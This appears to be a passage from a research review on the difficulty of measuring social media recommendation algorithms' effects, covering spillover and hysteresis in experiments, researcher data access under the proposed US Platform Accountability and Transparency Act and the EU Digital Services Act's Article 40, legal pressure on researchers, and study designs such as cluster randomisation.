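A feed algorithm's effect on a whole society may differ from the sum of its direct effects on individuals. During the 2010 American congressional elections, an experiment on Facebook let users tell their friends that they had voted. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that it produced 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through users' friends. Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 2012 presidential election, and voting rose again (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017). Both experiments tested a message about voting, so they do not show how much friends would multiply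 the effects of a feed algorithm.

Some effects show hysteresis, meaning that they depend on history and may persist after their cause is removed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of asking long-time users of the language app Duolingo to stop for a week. Their language skills would barely decline, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing.

A short experiment on a slow process may give misleading results. For example, smokers who quit for two weeks often become irritable and gain weight, while the health benefits take much longer to appear. Likewise, in the feedback loop between users and recommenders, a change in taste may take many rounds of recommendations to have its full effect.

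The effects of one person's treatment can spill over to other people, including those in the comparison group. Someone with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through an algorithm and then shared. In the Meta experiments, most of the participants' friends kept their usual feeds.

### Whether these obstacles bias results towards zero

Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect that these obstacles will usually make measured effects too small. They object to treating experiments that find no effect as proof that platforms do little harm, which they say Budak and colleagues did in their review. Their argument is about such experiments in general, and they accept that some will overestimate effects.

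The argument works well for the kind of spillover in the Meta experiments. Suppose an algorithm raises support for a policy by 10 percentage points when everyone uses it, and people who turn it off still get 40% of that influence through their friends. An experiment that turns it off for a few people will measure an effect of only 6 points. But other kinds of spillover can exaggerate an effect. If a new algorithm helps some video creators by taking viewers from creators in the comparison group, the gap between the two groups will be larger than the overall gain in viewers.

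Because of hysteresis, turning an algorithm off is a poor way to measure its past influence. The result can still be a good estimate of what turning it off would do now, which a government considering mandatory chronological feeds would need to know. Some effects can also be reversed. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarized. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, removing hostile posts warmed people's feelings about as much as adding such posts cooled them. But the warming took a 91% cut in exposure, while the cooling took only a 23% increase, so the effect may still be harder to undo than to create.

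Feedback over time can also make an effect grow or fade, so a short experiment can underestimate or overestimate its long-term size. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X, participants who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about five points lower on a 100-point scale while using the site, but the survey afterward found no significant difference in emotions.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a case in which a collective effect was overestimated. Community Notes, X's system for adding user-written fact-checks to posts, appeared to have a large effect on misinformation where notes were attached. But many posts never receive a note, and influential accounts can spread a false claim widely before one appears. A model based on data from the 2020 American election predicted that the system would barely reduce people's overall exposure to misinformation, and a later observational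 study found that notes arrived too slowly to significantly reduce engagement with it.

Experiments are therefore most likely to underestimate an algorithm's effects when they are short and remove the algorithm for a few established users whose friends keep it. The Meta experiments fit this description. Liu and colleagues' experiments fit it less well, because participants watched videos alone and received more slanted recommendations rather than losing an algorithm. Hysteresis and spillover probably don't explain why these participants' opinions changed so little, but the short viewing time might.

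An algorithm with no influence would also produce a null result, so a null result is not evidence of a hidden effect. The difference between the effects of turning X's algorithm on and turning it off is more direct evidence of hysteresis. From this difference, Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that effects on both political opinions and polarization are very likely to be asymmetrical. The experiment does not support this for polarization, which did not change when the algorithm was turned on or when it was turned off. The asymmetry in opinions could also arise because the people who had chosen the chronological feed were easier to influence. Turning the algorithm on and then off for the same people would help distinguish these explanations.

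## Data access, protection for researchers and better study designs

Even an experiment that turned the same people's algorithm on and then off could not show how each person and feed had influenced each other before it began. For that, researchers would need records that the platforms hold:

| Record | What it would help to separate |
|---|---|
| Every item the user saw, in order | A strong preference from a lack of alternatives |
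| Items the system could have shown but did not | The effect of ranking from the supply of content |
| Clicks, skips, searches and viewing time | Deliberate requests from inferred interests |
| When and how the user followed or dropped each account | Lasting changes in the network from today's ranking |
| The version of the algorithm in use at each moment | A change in the user from a change in the software |

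Suppose 60% of the posts in someone's feed are about immigration. If 60% of the posts the system could have chosen were also about immigration, the ranking did not change the topic's share. If only 30% were, the ranking doubled it. But earlier recommendations may have influenced which accounts supply the available posts, so researchers would also need the history of follows.

The software version matters because platforms change their algorithms while studies are under way. Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, cite a critique of research from Meta's collaboration with academics in 2020. According to the critique, the research did not disclose that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithms because of the election, which made Meta's platforms seem better at curbing misinformation than they normally were. Przemyslaw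 Grabowicz co-wrote both the critique and the article citing it. If the critique is right, comparisons between the standard feed and a chronological one used a temporarily altered version of the standard algorithm.

Even complete records would leave some doubt about cause, because a person's tastes and feed can change together. Platforms could reduce that doubt by sharing the results of their A/B tests, which show different versions of a feature to different groups of users. In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns (2026) summarises a keynote in which Katrin Weller, of the German research institute GESIS, said that researchers have asked for these results.

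### The proposed American law

Lewandowsky, Robertson and DiResta support the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, according to Eastwood. Its sponsors released a draft in 2021 and formally introduced the bill in 2022, according to the Tech Policy Press article *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act Reintroduced in Senate*. Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Bill Cassidy, a Republican, introduced the current version on 1 December 2025, more than two years after the paper appeared.

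Under the bill, researchers would submit proposals to the National Science Foundation, a federal research funder. Senator Coons's office says in *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (2026) that platforms would have to make approved research possible under strict privacy protections. The legislative tracker PRIA, in *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, adds that researchers would have to work at American universities or nonprofit organisations, and that the law would cover platforms with at least 50 million monthly users in the United States. Platforms could appeal or explain why a request was not feasible.

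The bill would also require platforms to publish some information without a request, including posts that more than 10,000 people have seen and, at least every six months, a description of their recommender systems. These disclosures would not show what any one person saw, and a platform could change its algorithm many times between descriptions. Researchers would therefore have to get most of the records in the table through approved projects.

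The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee, and PRIA lists no votes on it. In September 2026, Boutopoulou's *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* still described it only as reintroduced. Bills lapse at the end of each Congress, so if this one does not pass by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### R Street's objections

Eastwood, who reviewed the 2023 paper for R Street, agrees that algorithms need more study but doubts that the law should force companies to take part. One reason is that users could lose their anonymity, and a data breach could expose them to identity theft. Eastwood prefers studies that people choose to join, as in Meta's experiments.

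The bill would exclude private messages, biometric data and precise locations, and would limit each request to what the project needs. That reduces the privacy risk, but a long viewing history can reveal a person's politics or health even without a name. Requiring consent would protect people better, but volunteers may differ from other users, and a scattered group cannot supply the network data needed to measure spillover. According to PRIA's summary, platforms would have to notify users about the sharing, but the summary does not mention asking their permission.

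Eastwood also raises the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The congressional testimony cited in support of this objection says that most businesses have "constitutional rights against being inspected or searched without warning or reason". This argument concerns searches more than speech, and a process that approves each project in advance would give companies both a warning and a reason. The harder question about speech is whether the government may compel a company to describe how it ranks content. The Knight First Amendment Institute supports the bill, but its statement praises the legal protection for researchers without addressing that question.

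Another objection concerns Section 230, which shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. Eastwood cites Stanford experts who want any transparency law to leave it intact. Congress could do that and still require access to data. PRIA's summary mentions no change to Section 230 and describes a new legal protection for platforms that follow the bill's safeguards. An earlier version, as summarised by the Office of Senator Chris Coons, would have barred lawsuits against platforms based solely on their giving data to approved researchers.

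Eastwood's preferred alternative, voluntary cooperation, has produced valuable research, including the Meta experiments. But companies can withdraw their help at any time. Boutopoulou notes that Twitter ended free access to its data for academics in 2023, and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for studying its platforms, in 2024. Pierri and colleagues say that some platforms would rather test researchers' hypotheses themselves than share data. Pierri and colleagues have an interest in wider access, but they also report that the official independent observer of the Meta collaboration, who had watched a voluntary arrangement from the inside, concluded that laws enabling independent research were indispensable.

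### How Article 40 works

The European Union already has such a law in Article 40 of its Digital Services Act. The article applies to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, generally those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission gave ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox this designation in August 2026.

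One part of the article gives researchers access to data that anyone can see on a platform. Another lets "vetted researchers" request non-public data, such as records of what individual users saw. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain the procedure for non-public data:

1. The researcher decides what to request. Platforms should publish catalogues of their data, but researchers may also ask for data that the catalogues leave out.
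2. The researcher applies through an online portal. The application must show that the researcher belongs to a research institution, has no commercial interests in the work, can keep the data secure and will publish the results free of charge. It must also explain why the data are necessary for studying a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as harm to elections, public health or children.
3. The regulator in the country where the platform is based decides. Researchers can apply through their own national regulator, which gives an initial assessment. The deciding regulator has 80 working days to send the platform a "reasoned request" or explain a refusal, although it can take longer if it gives notice.
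4. The platform can ask the regulator to amend the request, for example because the data do not exist. Commercial secrecy may justify tighter security but not an automatic refusal. The platform can also propose mediation, which does not bind the regulator.
5. The researcher receives the data or works with them in a secure computing environment. The platform should also supply documentation such as changelogs, which record changes to its systems or data.

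In principle, researchers could use this procedure to request any of the records in the table. They would have to present a study of feedback between users and algorithms as research on a systemic risk, and Weller notes that they would have to apply separately for each platform. They would not have to be based in the EU.

### A rejected application and the record so far

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi were part of a team that applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. In *If at first you don't succeed*, they explain that they wanted to study whether paid influencers and political livestreams on TikTok had unfairly amplified candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that were hard to collect through TikTok's research tool, and for non-public data, including posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its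 rules.

The team applied through the Dutch regulator, but TikTok's European base is in Ireland, so the Irish regulator made the decision. It rejected the application on 19 February 2026 for failing five of seven criteria. The team had not proved that its members qualified as vetted researchers, partly because it sent documents that were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. The team had also said too little about its independence from commercial interests, its data security, why it needed the data and periods requested, and how it would publish results without exposing personal data.

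Two of the team's members had taken part in a pilot project on this procedure. Goanta and Iamnitchi conclude that researchers should treat an application as a legal case brought by their university, with help from its lawyers and security staff, rather than as a grant proposal. They accept that such sensitive data need strict safeguards. Their case shows that experienced researchers can fail at the paperwork, but not whether a platform would hand over the data after an approval.

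By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media platforms, and the main subjects included illegal content, advertising and AI features. In *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, Brandstätter (2026) reported that a Commission official said no researcher had yet obtained access but the process was improving. In mid-September, nearly eleven months after the portal opened, Weller said that regulators had still not approved any application for non-public data. Weller also called the platforms' data catalogues superficial, which makes it hard for researchers to know what to request.

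Researchers have had more success with public data, for which they apply to the platforms directly. Bruns writes that X rejected about three quarters of applications while TikTok approved about three quarters, although these figures rely partly on researchers' own reports. The Commission can fine platforms that break the Act up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover, and it fined X in its first decision that a company had done so. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data.

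The UK is at an earlier stage. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives the government power to create a data access system for researchers studying online safety. In September 2026 a taskforce proposed an independent body that could obtain data from platforms, according to its report's lead author, Boutopoulou. The taskforce also recommended clearer rules for collecting public data automatically and easier ways for users to donate their own data. Amy Orben, who co-chaired the taskforce, also co-wrote the article on experiments with Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues.

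### Lawsuits and political pressure

A right to request data does not protect researchers who collect it themselves. Pierri and colleagues report that representatives of some platforms alluded to possible legal action against researchers and campaign groups in meetings about the EU law. They cite as precedents X's lawsuit against an organisation that monitors hate speech, which X lost in March 2024, and X's challenge to a German court decision that would have forced it to share data with researchers. Even a failed lawsuit can be costly for a small organisation, and Pierri and colleagues note that universities have much smaller legal teams than the platforms.

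They also say that political pressure and legal costs have led to entire research labs being dismantled, and cite coverage of the Stanford Internet Observatory's shutdown. DiResta was working there when she and her coauthors asked for stronger protection in the 2023 paper.

The American bill would protect journalists and researchers from lawsuits by platforms when they collect publicly available information in the public interest and take reasonable steps to protect privacy. Coons has also drafted a U.S. Senate amendment that would add a similar protection to a bill on the sexual exploitation of children. The UK taskforce also proposed legal protection for automated collection. None of the three proposals is law. The EU has gone further by requiring platforms to provide public data and by fining X. This should make researchers less dependent on methods that could get them sued.

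How much the American protection would help work like Robertson's browser-extension study depends on which methods the final law allowed, because a personalised page is not public in the way a post is. Protection from lawsuits would also do little against political pressure or the loss of government funding.

### Randomising connected groups

Better access would also allow better experiments. To reduce spillover, Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend assigning whole groups of connected people to the same feed. In the earlier example, 40% of an algorithm's influence still reached people through friends, so an experiment measured only 6 points of a 10-point effect. Suppose instead that a few groups turn the algorithm off together, and three quarters of each person's friends are in the same group. Only a quarter of their friends then keep the algorithm. If the influence that gets through is proportional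 to that share, it falls from 40% to 10%, and the experiment measures 9 points.

This accuracy comes with a loss of precision, because people in the same group tend to resemble one another and each extra member adds less information. Statisticians estimate the loss with the formula 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* measures how similar its members are on the outcome. With 10,000 people in groups of 100 and a modest *ρ* of 0.05, the result is 5.95, so the experiment would be about as precise as one that assigned 1,700 people individually. Since many effects in this field are small, researchers would need very large samples.

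Outside researchers would also need to know who is connected to whom, and platforms hold most of that information. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that platforms have long used group randomisation to test their own products, yet the Meta collaboration assigned people individually. Outsiders can sometimes use existing groups, such as Reddit communities or towns.

### Longer tests of specific changes

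Bak-Coleman and colleagues also want experiments to last longer, so slow effects have time to appear. Few people will give up a platform for a year, but many might accept a small change to their feed for that long. This is one reason they favour testing specific changes over trying to measure the total effect of social media. For example, researchers could test whether ranking posts by engagement leads teenagers to use a platform more than is good for them. They could also test a feed that ranks hostile posts lower, as Piccardi and colleagues did for a week, or a change in what creators earn from certain kinds of videos.

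Such tests have a clear comparison and could help a platform or government decide what to change, but they would not show how much an algorithm has already changed society. For that, Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose combining several kinds of evidence, as climate scientists and public health researchers do when they cannot experiment on a whole system. Long-term observation can reveal trends, experiments can test possible causes, and simulations can explore how individual effects might build up across a network. Experiments could also provide realistic numbers for simulations like that of Chaney and colleagues.

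Agreement between methods is most convincing when the methods have different weaknesses. The YouTube studies of browsing records and of automated accounts with real viewing histories share one weakness, because earlier recommendations may have influenced the people whose records or histories they used.

### An experiment on readers and an algorithm together

Most of the experiments in the previous section changed a feed and measured people's responses. Matias (2023), in *Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news*, instead tried to change what people did and measured how an algorithm responded. The study took place on r/worldnews, a Reddit community with more than 14 million members. Its volunteer moderators gave Matias's software access to the community and listed news sites that members often reported as inaccurate.

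When someone posted an article from one of these sites, the software randomly assigned the discussion to one of three conditions. In one, a message at the top asked readers to check the article and share links to evidence. In another, the message also suggested voting down unreliable articles. The remaining discussions had no message. The study covered 1,104 discussions between December 2016 and February 2017.

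Both messages made readers more likely to post links. Matias and the community had expected this extra activity to make Reddit's algorithm promote the articles, so that checking false news would spread it further. The preplanned analysis showed no clear effect on ranking. In a later exploratory analysis, the message that mentioned only checking lowered articles by as many as 25 places out of 300 on average. Reddit's first page usually showed fewer than ten articles, so a drop of that size could hide one from most readers.

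The exploratory result needs replication, especially since adding the suggestion to vote articles down produced no detectable change in rank. Spillover could also have exaggerated the result, because articles from different conditions competed in the same ranking, and pushing one down could lift another in the comparison group. Matias adjusted for the number of other articles with messages in the ranking at the time, which the planned analysis had not done.

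Both messages lowered articles' overall vote scores, which probably explains part of any drop in ranking. But Matias could not see individual votes or how the algorithm worked, and had to leave out the first ten days of data because Reddit changed its ranking system. Reddit's designation under the Digital Services Act in August 2026 gives researchers a legal way to request such records, if regulators begin to approve applications.
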